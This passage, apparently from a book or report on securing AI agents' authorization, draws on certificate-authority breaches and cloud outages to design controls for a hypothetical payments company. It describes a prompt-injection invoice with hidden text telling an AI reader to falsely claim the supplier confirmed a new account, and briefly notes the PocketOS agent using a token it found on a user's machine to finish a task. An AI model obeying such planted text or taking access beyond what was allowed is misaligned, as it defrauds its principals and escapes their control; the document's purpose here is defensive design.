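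On 17 June 2011 the intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, then moved into the office network. On 1 July the intruder reached the CA servers by tunnelling through machines they already controlled. The firewall should have kept the network's 24 segments apart, but its rules contained many exceptions. According to SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*, Fox-IT also found that the passwords on the most critical servers were easy to guess.

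The intruder first tried to issue a certificate on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. The servers issued 283 false certificates that day and 124 more on 18 July, then repeated that second batch on 20 July, for a total of at least 531.

The intruder could sign with DigiNotar's active keys without stealing them from the HSM. Each key had to be activated with a smartcard before it could sign, but six of the eight CA servers were signing revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key. DigiNotar had almost no records of when its staff had used the smartcards. The smartcard for certificates used in shop payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion. If so, the intruder couldn't have signed with the keys that card activated, despite controlling the server that used them.

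DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after its staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the back office's records. They revoked the false certificates they could identify and thought they had contained the problem. But the logs were on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had deleted database records. The logs also left out serial numbers, which DigiNotar needed to revoke a certificate. One certificate that the staff missed was valid for every address ending in google.com.

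For weeks, someone used a valid certificate from DigiNotar to pose as Google. The attacker probably planted false entries in the internet's address directory, so that users trying to reach Gmail were connected to the attacker's server, which presented the certificate. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid, and those queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attacker could have read these users' email and collected their passwords. On 28 August, one user posted a warning from Chrome, which had blocked the page because of an extra check it applied to certificates for Google's own sites.

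DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On Fox-IT's advice, it then changed its status service to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones, so the service would not approve any false certificates that nobody had found.

The intruder had also taken over the server that issued government certificates. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took control of its operations, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Services such as DigiD, the login system that citizens use for government websites, relied on DigiNotar's certificates, so the government had to get replacements from other CAs. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, more than three weeks after the government had publicly declared them untrustworthy. In November, the tax administration was still using some certificates, after taking extra precautions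 and accepting the remaining risk.

### DigiCert: the wrong person collects a valid certificate

On 2 April 2026, someone posing as a customer contacted the support chat of DigiCert, a large American CA, and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It contained a Windows screensaver, which runs as a program. *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes DigiCert's incident report on what followed. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) gives a fuller timeline from the same report.

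Security software blocked four attempts to deliver the file. The fifth infected a support analyst's computer. DigiCert's staff found the infection the next day, dealt with it and concluded that the incident was over. But the same trick had worked on a second analyst, whose computer didn't have the security software. The staff hadn't checked for that in their first investigation, so the second infection lasted until 14 April.

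DigiCert's support portal let analysts see a customer's account as the customer would. They couldn't place orders, but they could see the initialization codes for code-signing certificates that DigiCert had approved and the customer hadn't yet collected. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* quotes DigiCert as explaining that a code and an approved order were enough to obtain the certificate. The attacker collected 27 certificates this way and held the private keys for them, though the certificates carried the names of real customers.

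Outsiders had linked 11 of the 27 certificates to a malware family called Zhong Stealer, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. It revoked all 27, plus another 33 whose codes the attacker might have seen. DigiCert had begun receiving reports of signed malware on 5 April but at first handled them as routine abuse. The company said it was lucky that a security researcher had pursued the matter with its support team.

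The weakness was in how DigiCert handed over the certificates, not in its decision to approve the orders, which real customers had placed. According to Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*, DigiCert had treated the codes as ordinary workflow data rather than credentials and never considered what an attacker could do from an analyst's computer. It has since hidden the codes from support staff and restricted the types of file that customers can send.

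Expel's *Introducing CylindricalCanine* attributes the attack to part of a Chinese cybercrime group called GoldenEyeDog. The group has used at least 75 certificates since 2024 (Antipov, 2026, *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*), so DigiCert's support desk can't have been its only source.

### Sigstore: one signature that fits every message

Sigstore, a widely used system, lets open-source developers sign software without having to protect a key for years. A developer logs in through an existing account, such as email, and receives a login token. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, exchanges the token for a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer's computer creates a new key pair, signs the software and deletes the private key.

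An attacker who steals a login token should be able to sign things for only a few minutes. People often check these signatures long after the ten-minute period has ended, so the verifier also needs evidence, such as a signed timestamp, that the signature was made during that period.

Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that made this power permanent. It involved Ed25519, a common signature method. An Ed25519 signature has two parts, R and S. The verifier computes a digest, h, from R, the public key A and the message, and then checks that

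S × B = R + h × A

where B is a fixed value that everyone uses. B, R and A are points on a curve, but for this purpose they add and multiply much as numbers do. Normally, changing the message changes h, so the two sides no longer match.

One point on the curve behaves like zero. If the public key A is that point, h × A is zero whatever h is, and the check shrinks to S × B = R, which doesn't depend on the message. Anyone can satisfy this equation by setting S to zero and R to the zero point, and the resulting 64-byte signature is valid for every message. Sigstore accepted this point as a public key.

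An attacker with a stolen login token could get a certificate for the zero key and have the fixed signature timestamped within the ten minutes. Because the timestamp covers the signature rather than the software, the attacker could attach the same signature, timestamp and certificate to a new malicious program years later, and the program would pass every check.

Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. The odd key and the timestamp rule were dangerous only in combination, so anyone testing the parts separately would probably have missed the problem. Chainguard found it with one of its own commercial products, an AI-driven scanner that attacks running software.

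A verifier can also accept the wrong party when a name passes to a new owner. npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, lets developers link a package to a named repository on GitHub, which can then publish new versions automatically. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name could publish to the linked package. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that links now expire after 48 hours if they haven't been validated. The payments company would create the same weakness if it gave a retired agent's number to a new agent while some service still honoured the old agent's permissions.

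### What each control would have stopped

DigiNotar's back office already had a record of the certificates it had approved, but DigiNotar compared certificates with this record only after they were signed, and only when the test was working. If a separate signing service had refused to use the HSM without a matching approval, control of the CA servers alone would not have let the intruder sign certificates. The intruder was also in the office network and might have forged approvals, but that would have required breaking into another system.

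DigiCert separated approval from issuance, but its approval didn't determine who could collect the certificate. If customers had been required to submit a public key with each order, and the approval had covered that key, a thief with the initialization code could have collected only a certificate for that key, which the thief couldn't use without the customer's private key.

Checking a requester in several ways helps only if an attacker can't defeat every check with the same trick. DigiCert's support portal required a login tied to the analyst's device, but the attacker was working from that device, so the login offered no protection. A confirmation sent to the customer before collection would not have depended on the analyst's computer. If Sigstore had required a second proof of identity, one stolen token would not have been enough.

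Even independent checks may establish only that a company exists. Expel's *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks* describes impersonating a company as the most common way criminals get code-signing certificates today. According to the CA/Browser Forum (2025), the industry body that sets rules for CAs, other criminals set up shell companies and wait until the companies are old enough, for example three years, to avoid extra checks. Some take over dormant companies in places with lax company registers. Copies of identity documents also prove less than they used to. *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, November 2026) describes a separate breach that exposed customers' passports and driving licences.

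Rate limits would have reduced the number of false DigiNotar certificates, but the attack on Gmail users needed only one. The limit would also have had to be enforced outside the CA servers, because the intruder had full administrative rights on them. At DigiCert, a per-customer limit might have missed 27 certificates spread over several accounts. A daily limit on how many codes one analyst could view would have been more likely to catch them. No limit at Fulcio would have helped against the Sigstore attack, because the attacker didn't need to return to Fulcio after getting the first certificate.

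Narrow scopes would have helped more in DigiNotar's case. A CA's own certificate can limit which website names the CA may issue certificates for. DigiNotar served mainly Dutch professionals and public bodies, so restricting it to addresses ending in ".nl" would probably have affected little of its business. Any browser that enforced the restriction would have rejected its certificate for Google. In Sigstore's case, a narrow scope limited the damage because the attacker could sign only in the name of the stolen token's owner.

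Limiting certificates to named purposes kept DigiNotar's breach from spreading further. Of the 531 false certificates, 187 had "Root CA" in their names, which suggests the intruder hoped to create new certificate authorities. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues recovered 333 of the false certificates and found none that had the mark permitting a holder to issue others and none meant for signing code. Such limits protect only people whose software checks them, and some software ignores the mark. These limits would not have helped against DigiCert's attacker, who wanted code-signing certificates and used them to sign code.

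### Controls for an issuer of agent permissions

The payments company's issuer handles about three token requests a second, far too many for people to review. The company could split the issuer into two services on separate machines. An approval service would examine each request and sign a record of its decision with its own key. A signing service, connected to the HSM, would check that record before signing the token or payment approval. The signing service would be harder to break into because it needs very little code and should accept requests only from the approval service.

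The signing service should take each agent's public key from a protected register, not from the request. An intruder who controlled the approval service could then get tokens for real agents, but couldn't use them without those agents' private keys. Support engineers also shouldn't be able to see a setup code that is enough to register a new agent's key, because that would repeat DigiCert's mistake.

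Approvals for large payments remain dangerous, because the intruder could send a false invoice and let an uncompromised agent supply the token. The signing service should enforce its own limits. If the company normally makes 200 large payments a day, worth $4 million, the service could stop signing at 250 payments or $5 million until two managers agree to raise the limit. A successful attack might still cost the company $5 million, but not everything in its account.

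The company should also deactivate the approval key when no reviewers are on duty. That rule would have blocked the 283 false certificates DigiNotar issued on 10 July, since it was a Sunday. The token key has to stay active because agents work at all hours.

Both the register and the payment service should reject the zero key. Suppose the register accepted it for agent 4127. Anyone who saw one of the agent's tokens could then use it to forge payment orders, because the same fixed signature would be valid for every order. The payment service checks expiry against its own clock, so the forgeries would work only until the token expired. That check doesn't protect an auditor reviewing last month's approvals, who needs either a timestamp that covers both the payment details and the signature, or a record made by the payment service at the time.

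Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, reports that in September NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, completed official guidance for companies that issue tokens. But an attacker can persuade an honest agent to ask for the wrong thing without stealing or forging a token.

### When the approver has read the attacker's text

Suppose an attacker emails the company an invoice for $18,500 that appears to come from a real supplier but gives a new bank account. In text too faint for a person to notice, the attacker instructs any AI system reading the invoice to report that the supplier has confirmed the account by phone. Agent 4127 reads the invoice and asks for approval, adding a note that the supplier has confirmed the new account. The agent's certificate, token and signature are genuine. A reviewer who trusts the note will approve the payment,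 and the authority will sign it.

Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, as a way around authorization, in which an outsider's text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. They argue that a decision should consider both who delegated the authority and where the content behind the request came from. An agent may be allowed to read an email inbox that strangers can write to. In the example, an authorized agent makes the request using an account number from a stranger's attachment.

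The approver should compare the request with information the attacker couldn't have written. For a supplier payment, the approval service can look up the supplier's usual bank account in the company's records. If the request names a different account, someone should call the supplier on a number already on file, not one printed on the invoice. The reviewer's screen should leave out the agent's note or clearly label it as unverified.

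An automated reviewer needs the same outside information. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands, but nobody had written those commands to fool it, and it could block a much smaller share of deliberately misleading text. Even at 89%, an attacker who sent ten differently worded invoices would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one past it, if each attempt were independent. Freezing a supplier's requests after two refusals would cut that chance to about 21%. DigiCert's attacker succeeded on the fifth attempt, so a series of blocked attempts is a reason to stop and investigate.

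The company could also restrict what the reviewing model reads. If the model received only the account number, the amount, the invoice number and the supplier's number in the company's records, an attacker would have almost no room for persuasive text, but the model would have little basis for judging whether the invoice made sense. It might be better to let the model read the whole invoice but only object to a payment, while ordinary code and a person decide whether to approve it. If the attacker's text fooled the model, the company would lose one safeguard, but the other checks would still apply.

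Human reviewers are also vulnerable because, like DigiCert's analysts, they must open files from strangers. NewMaxx recommends separating the right to view something from the right to act on it. At the payments company, reviewers could open invoices on an isolated machine and submit their decisions from another, so that malware in an invoice couldn't submit an approval.

These measures don't protect payments that no reviewer sees. A misled agent could split the $18,500 into two payments of $9,250, each too small to require approval. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization. The payment service could add up each day's payments to an account and require approval once the total passes $10,000, but an attacker could respond by using several accounts. Requiring approval for the first payment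 to any new account, whatever the amount, would send those payments to a reviewer. New accounts are probably rare enough for reviewers to check each one properly.

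## Deciding what agents do when the authority cannot answer

Even a well-defended authority sometimes cannot answer because a server crashes, a certificate expires or a network link breaks. The verifier then has to decide without it. A verifier that fails open allows the action, and one that fails closed refuses it. Neither rule suits every action an agent takes, so the designer has to choose one for each kind of action.

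### What each mistake costs

Suppose the payments company's authority is down for three hours. Let q be the share of requests in that time that the authority would have refused, R the cost of refusing a good request, and W the cost of allowing a bad one. Failing open is cheaper on average when

q × W < (1 − q) × R

If a three-hour delay in paying a $4,000 invoice costs the company $2 and paying a thief costs it $4,000, failing open (letting the agent act without an answer) is cheaper only when fewer than about 1 in 2,000 requests are bad. An agent might instead want to freeze payments to a supplier whose invoices look forged. A mistaken freeze might cost $50 in phone calls, while a delay might let $18,500 go to the forger. Failing open is then cheaper even if 99% of the freezes are mistakes.

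Estimating q is hard because an attacker may cause the outage. A thief who has hijacked an agent but can't get approvals could flood the authority with traffic until it stops answering, then send false invoices to a payment service that fails open. Perhaps 1 large request in 10,000 is bad on an ordinary day, but most could be bad during an outage that a thief caused. Any action a thief would want to take should therefore fail closed.

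Failing closed lets anyone who can flood the authority with requests stop every large payment. But the company would notice within minutes and could send the payments later, whereas it might never recover stolen money.

The payments company might adopt these rules:

| Action | Cost of a wrong refusal | Cost of a wrong permission | Would a thief cause an outage for it? | Rule during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
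| Read an assigned invoice | Work waits | Small leak of information | Unlikely | Allow, if the agent had permission when the outage began |
| Pay $4,000 to an account used before | Slight delay | Up to $4,000 | Possibly | Allow until the token or a spending limit runs out |
| Pay $18,500 | Delay, perhaps a late fee | $18,500 | Yes | Refuse and queue |
| Pay a new account | Delay | The whole payment | Yes | Refuse and queue |
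| Delete a database | Almost nothing | Loss of the business's records | Yes, to do damage | Refuse |
| Freeze a suspicious supplier | More fraud | One late payment | Only to cause disruption | Allow, and tell a person |

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google Cloud rents computing to other companies. Its Service Control program checks requests from customers' software, including whether each one is authorized and within the customer's usage limit. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints in full Google's incident report, which describes how one faulty policy stopped this program worldwide.

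Each region had its own copy of Service Control and its own database of policies. On 29 May, Google added a quota check and released it region by region, so that any fault would show up in one place first. But the new code ran only when a policy triggered it, and none did during the release. The code couldn't handle missing data, and Google had not put it behind a setting that let engineers turn it on gradually.

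At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the databases. Google copies quota policies worldwide, so within seconds every region had the blank fields. Each copy of Service Control tried to read them, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new check had an emergency bypass switch, which Google calls a "red button". The bypass was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after about 40, and the smaller regions began to recover. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, the restarting copies all went to the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to slow the restarts and divert some of the load, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

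The payments company could suffer the same second failure. If 10,000 agents without tokens each retry every second, the issuer gets 10,000 requests a second when it comes back, but its HSM can make only 100 signatures a second. Most requests fail, and the agents try again. The usual remedy is randomized exponential backoff, in which each agent waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. If 10,000 requests were spread over five minutes, about 33 would arrive each second.

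Running in several places didn't help Google's customers. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had an outage of 2 hours and 56 minutes in all three zones it used, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Its staff couldn't open a support case because Google's console was down. They also couldn't reach GitLab's handbook, which held the emergency procedures, and their measurements had gaps because GitLab stored them with Google. Google's public status page also ran on the failed systems, so the first notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

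According to BTW Media, most programs already running kept going, but customers lost the ability to change things, such as starting a new machine or redirecting traffic. A recovery plan that begins with "start a new server" would have needed permission from the system that had failed.

ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) adds measurements taken outside Google. Google could still verify who users were but not what they were allowed to do. Requests to Spotify steadily returned "unauthorized" responses, apparently because some copies of Service Control treated a blank policy as one that allowed nothing. An agent that receives this response can't tell an outage from a revocation. The payments company's verifier should therefore send a separate "no decision" response, which tells the agent to wait.

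Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that requests could continue if one check failed. BTW Media argues that failing open suits a quota check, because Google can settle the bill later, but that letting requests skip an authorization check could do more harm than an outage. BTW Media is right, and this difference is a reason to keep the two kinds of check in separate programs.

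A safety check on an AI model can cause the same kind of outage. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change disrupted a filtering service used by all of Google's Gemini models, and customers' requests failed more often than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). An agent built on those models could have been unable to work even with a valid token.

### Firefox's expired certificate

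An authority can also fail while all its servers are running. Firefox loads add-ons only if their signature leads back to Mozilla's root key. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate. It expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019, and most add-ons stopped working.

The failure spread gradually because each browser rechecked its add-ons about every 24 hours, on its own schedule. Mozilla immediately sent out a change that suppressed the rechecks, which in effect made Firefox fail open for add-ons that were still working. This was sensible because the add-ons had not changed.

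Mozilla made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, so that existing signatures would match it, because re-signing every add-on would have taken too long. The root key needed to sign the new certificate was in an offline HSM, and an engineer had to drive there. The first few attempts produced the wrong certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. The fix was ready in less than 9 hours, then took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. An offline root protects well against theft, but anyone who relies on one should rehearse an urgent signing.

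Mozilla delivered the fix through a system meant for experiments because it was the fastest channel. Some users had to turn on data collection to receive it, and Mozilla later had to delete data it hadn't wanted. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports eight versions of the fix and six new browser releases before the repair was complete.

Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that the Mozilla team running the signing system knew the certificate was about to expire but believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. Firefox did ignore them for individual add-ons' certificates, but not for the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested the browser with its clock set forward. The payments company could do this cheaply by running a test copy of its whole system with the clock 90 days ahead. Whatever fails there will fail in the real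 system in 90 days unless someone fixes it.

A Mozilla root certificate was due to expire on 14 March 2025. This time Mozilla warned users beforehand that they could lose add-ons if they didn't update (*Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration*).

### Apple's slow server

On 12 November 2020, many Mac users couldn't open their apps for several hours. When a user opens an app, the Mac checks with an Apple server whether the developer's certificate has been revoked. If the Mac is offline, the app opens anyway. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) explains that this fallback didn't work when Apple's server was reachable but failing, because the Mac kept waiting for a response.

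Apple had chosen to fail open but had not decided how long the Mac should wait before doing so. Every verifier needs a time limit after which it treats a slow authority as unavailable. Testers should slow the authority down as well as disconnect it, since those are different faults.

An attacker can also exploit the fallback. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* points out that blocking the connection to Apple's server can prevent the check. SentinelOne advises users who face another such outage to disconnect from the internet, open the app and reconnect. That is good advice for a stranded user, but malware could do the same, so the check is useful mainly against software that doesn't control the Mac's connection.

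A downloaded list of revoked certificates would keep working during an outage. Apple had apparently used one before, but it was updated only every couple of weeks, while the online check could block bad software within minutes. A compromise is to store recent answers for a limited time. SentinelOne relays reports that Macs had stored an answer for about 5 minutes and that Apple extended this to as much as 12 hours after the outage, though its writer couldn't reproduce the result. With 12-hour storage, an app opened in the morning would still open during an afternoon outage, but so might malware whose certificate Apple had just revoked.

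Apple promised stronger protection against server failure and a setting to turn the checks off. Nine months later, The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) reported seeing no more outages but finding no such setting. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* doesn't mention one either, although it explains how to override some warnings for a single app.

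### How long a token should last

The payments company faces Apple's choice each time it sets the lifetime of a token. Suppose each token lasts L hours and agents renew at half-life, at evenly spread times. When the issuer goes down, every agent has between L/2 and L hours left. Nobody stops in the first L/2 hours. After that, agents stop at a steady rate until none is working at L hours. An outage of D hours therefore stops this share of the agents:

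max(0, (D − L/2) / (L/2)), capped at 1

The outages at Google Cloud, GitLab and Cloudflare on 12 June 2025 lasted about two and a half to three hours, so three hours is a reasonable outage length to test.

| Token lifetime | Agents stopped by the end of a three-hour outage | Working time lost by 10,000 agents | Longest a stolen token works | Actions in that time, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
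| 1 hour | All | 22,500 agent-hours | 1 hour | 60 |
| 4 hours | Half | 2,500 agent-hours | 4 hours | 240 |
| 6 hours | None | None | 6 hours | 360 |
| 24 hours | None | None | 24 hours | 1,440 |

Extending the limit from one hour to four prevents almost 90% of the lost work. An extension from six hours to 24 prevents no more losses in this outage and gives a thief four times as long. It would help only in a much longer failure, such as Firefox's.

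The company can do better by having agents renew their tokens before they expire. If agents renew a four-hour token every hour, each always has at least three hours left, so a three-hour outage stops no agents. In general, a token's lifetime has to be at least the length of the outage plus the time between renewals. The issuer would sign about three tokens a second, the same as with one-hour tokens renewed at expiry.

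A longer-lived token also needs a higher cap on the number of payments. At one payment a minute, an honest agent would use up a cap of 50 in 50 minutes and then need the issuer. A cap of 240 would last four hours, but a thief could take almost $2.4 million before reaching it.

The company can also keep the ability to block agents separate from the system that issues their tokens. If the payment service keeps its own list of blocked agents, an engineer can add agent 4127 to it while the issuer is down, and the service will immediately reject that agent's token. This makes a four-hour token much less risky, provided someone notices when it is stolen. Editing the list should not require logging in through the issuer.

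### Relying on the last good answer

A cached decision is an earlier answer that the verifier, or a backup authority, reuses. Microsoft's Entra ID, an identity provider for many companies, has had such a backup since 2021. Microsoft runs it on separate systems and network paths, so a fault in the main service shouldn't affect it. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the backup stores tokens and sessions for up to three days.

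If Microsoft's main service fails, the backup issues new tokens to users who already have a session. Microsoft says these renewals make up more than 90% of authentications. The backup can't start new sessions or admit guests. It checks the customer's access rules again before issuing a token, and doesn't issue one if the user's access was recently revoked or restricted. Microsoft tests the backup continuously by sending it a small, random share of ordinary requests.

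Virtualization Review notes that changes to group membership don't work during an outage. If a company controlled its agents through group membership, it couldn't stop a misbehaving agent during an outage by removing it from a group. It would have to block the agent at each service instead.

Cloudflare had a similar problem during its outage on the same day as Google's. Its Access service shut out human users, but Cloudflare reports that software could still log in with service tokens, so an agent with one could have kept working. Updates from customers' identity systems also failed, and a company trying to remove a user's access might have had to repeat the request later.

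After further outages that year, Cloudflare adopted a rule it calls "fail stale". In an account of work it finished in 2026, Cloudflare says its systems now use the last good configuration where possible, and fail open or closed only if there isn't one. For the payments company, this would mean keeping yesterday's payment rules if today's arrived blank. The payment service should put an age limit on old rules, because an attacker who expects a stricter rule could block the update and keep the old one in force.

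A cached answer is no use for a new $18,500 invoice, because the authority has never evaluated that invoice. Even if the payment service has a record that the authority approved earlier payments to the same account, those approvals don't show that the new invoice is genuine.

### Reserve licences and baseline rulesets

A reserve licence is one the authority has signed in advance, like the four spares that would keep one of Petrie's chips running for 26 days. The regulator could keep some power to stop the chip by having the manufacturer hold the spares and release one a week unless told otherwise. A stop order would take effect within about a week instead of four. But the manufacturer would belong on the list of authorities, because it could release all the spares at once or withhold them.

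In the flexHEG proposal, a chip whose licence or full set of rules expires could instead revert to a baseline ruleset, a short list of computations that it always allows. Petrie and colleagues compare this list to a "bill of rights" for the chip's owner, because no authority could take those uses away by refusing a licence.

One version would allow any work on a small cluster of chips, as long as its outside connection was too slow for it to join a larger cluster. Another would allow jobs that an authority had signed as safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards. If authorities signed most popular models, many chips that only run finished models might never need a licence.

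For the payments company, that would remove the regulator as a single point of failure. The company's 200 chips could keep running the agents' model through an outage of any length. But the regulator would also lose the power to stop the model on those chips, even if the model later proved dangerous. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a model's dangers may become clear only long after its release. They also warn that forcing owners to update a baseline ruleset would be hard, so nobody could reliably close a loophole in one.

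The small-cluster rule works better for limiting the training of large models than for controlling agents. Training across many chips requires a fast connection, but an agent can send a payment order or a command to delete a database over a slow one, because each is only a few hundred characters. A regulator that wanted to stop agents would have to rely on other controls, such as the services that check their tokens.

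### Emergency overrides

An override, which lets a person bypass the authority, is the most flexible remedy and the easiest to misuse. Anyone who can invoke it can permit any action it covers, so stolen override access may be as useful to an attacker as the signing key.

During the June outage, Cloudflare used an override to keep letting visitors through Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots. The override worked, but while it was on, Turnstile's validation service could accept the same token more than once. If the payments company's override skipped the equivalent check, one approval could pay the same invoice twice. Cloudflare also had an emergency control for disconnecting its WARP software, which links users' devices to its network. That control failed because it depended on the same storage service as the affected systems.

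An override can cause an outage. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers used a "killswitch" to turn off some test rules. They had used it often, but never on a rule of that type, and it triggered an error that had gone unnoticed for years. The incident lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare's staff use its own security products to log in, so an outage can lock them out of the tools they need to end it. Before 2026, only a handful of people could get around this. Cloudflare has since built backup authorization routes for 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 staff in April 2026. This should speed up repairs, but it also gives attackers more people to impersonate or bribe.

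The payments company could keep a separate approval key in an HSM at another site and require two managers to use it together. The payment service would accept this key for four hours at a time, only for accounts the company had paid before, and only up to $1 million in total. It would still mark each approval as used. Urgent payments could then go out during an outage, and the company would know the most it could lose if someone obtained the key. The managers should use the key on a real payment every few months, since an untested key may not work.

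### Stopping in the middle of a task

Refusing an agent's next action isn't always safe. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask the company to confirm that a move is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out that day, but the requests for confirmation came faster than the company could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

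Waiting in traffic is itself risky for a car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped taxis could block emergency vehicles. Stanford CIS observed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so particular cars might have to be moved first to clear them. Each car's decision to stop could have been reasonable on its own but still have made things worse for the fleet.

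Waymo later paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back in waves. It is also giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it does so by leaving more decisions to the cars.

An invoice agent needs a safe way to stop when it loses authorization. Suppose agent 4127 is replacing a faulty payment, and its token expires after it cancels the old order but before it sends the new one. The supplier goes unpaid, and the records may show the invoice as settled. To prevent this, the agent should check before it starts that its token will outlast the task. The payment service could also allow a short grace period in which an agent may finish or undo a task it has already begun, but not start another. The service must keep its own record of open tasks and allow each agent only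 one, or a hijacked agent could open hundreds just before its token expired.

The agent may also lose contact just after sending a payment and not know whether it went through. If every order carries a unique number and the payment service executes each number only once, the agent can safely send the same order again when the service returns. Until then, it should save its progress, release any money it has reserved and put the task in a queue that people can see. It should not look for another way to finish the task, which is what the PocketOS agent did when it found a token on the user's machine.

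When a chip runs out of licensed computation, its agents can't do any of this, because the cleanup software stops too. Petrie's meter could give a warning first. With a tenth of a 6.6-day licence left, the agents would have about 16 hours to finish their work, and the company could move urgent tasks to people. Programs outside the chip would still have to cancel abandoned orders in case the warning failed or an agent ignored it.

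## Restraining insiders, owners and governments

Even if an authority keeps its key safe and its servers running, it can sign the wrong things because an employee, a new owner or a government official with legitimate control over it wants them signed.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority belonging to the American security company Symantec signed a certificate for google.com that Google hadn't requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015), in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, report that Google found it in the public Certificate Transparency logs. Logs run by Google and by DigiCert had both recorded it.

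Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) blames the improper certificates on employees who were testing a product, not on a break-in. The employees used a tool for requesting test certificates and entered domain names that belonged to other organizations. The team that approved such requests was supposed to allow only Symantec's own domains, but it didn't follow that procedure. Symantec reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates, some from as far back as 1995, and reported that 23 were improper.

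That count was much too low. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google found several more certificates in a few minutes of searching the public logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus about 2,500 for unregistered domains. Industry rules had allowed certificates for such domains until April 2014, and Symantec had failed to update its testing policy.

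Symantec said that its tool had destroyed the private keys and that the certificates had never left its laboratories. But Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* says that at least one certificate had reached the public logs and that Symantec's staff would have had access to the private keys. If so, a tester could have posed as Google. Google therefore wanted an outside auditor to check whether employees could have used the tool to get certificates for keys they controlled, and whether anyone could tamper with Symantec's own logs.

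In a later account that Mozilla quotes, Symantec admitted that some testers could use old tools to get certificates without review. Staff responsible for checking requests had skipped steps when the request came from a colleague, or had requested test certificates themselves. Symantec dismissed three people, but its audits for the year to November 2015 also found unauthorized employees who could issue certificates, and logs that nobody had reviewed.

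These employees apparently meant no harm, but a bribed employee could have used the same access. In May 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had paid some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' records. The agents couldn't move customers' money, so the criminals needed the records to trick customers into sending it. A corrupt reviewer at the payments company would be worth more to criminals, because the reviewer's approval releases the money directly.

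### Making wrongdoing take more than one person

The two-person rule requires two authorized people for a sensitive action. An HSM can enforce this by activating a key only after two employees each insert a smartcard. Separation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people, so that whoever adds a supplier's bank account can't also approve payments to it. Symantec employees who checked certificate requests broke this principle when they requested certificates themselves.

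Both rules also protect the staff. A criminal who threatens one reviewer gains little if that reviewer can't release a payment alone.

Collusion defeats both. Suppose the payments company has 20 reviewers, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing to take a bribe. The chance that at least one is willing is 64%, and the chance that at least two are is 26%. Requiring two reviewers more than halves the risk, but 26% is still high, and it would be higher if the reviewers were friends or answered to the same corrupt manager.

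The company can do better by having software choose the reviewers. If corrupt reviewers can choose their partners, two of them can approve any payment. If the software picks two of the 20 at random, a false invoice has a 1 in 190 chance of going to that pair. This works only if nobody can withdraw an invoice and resubmit it to get different reviewers. Neither reviewer should see the other's decision before making their own, or the second may trust a colleague, as Symantec's staff did.

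An administrator can undermine these controls by creating a second reviewer account and using both. If the two managers who can raise the daily limit of $5 million were also reviewers, they could approve false payments and remove the limit on them. The company's software should prevent anyone from holding more than one of the roles of reviewer, manager and administrator, and should require two people to change anyone's role.

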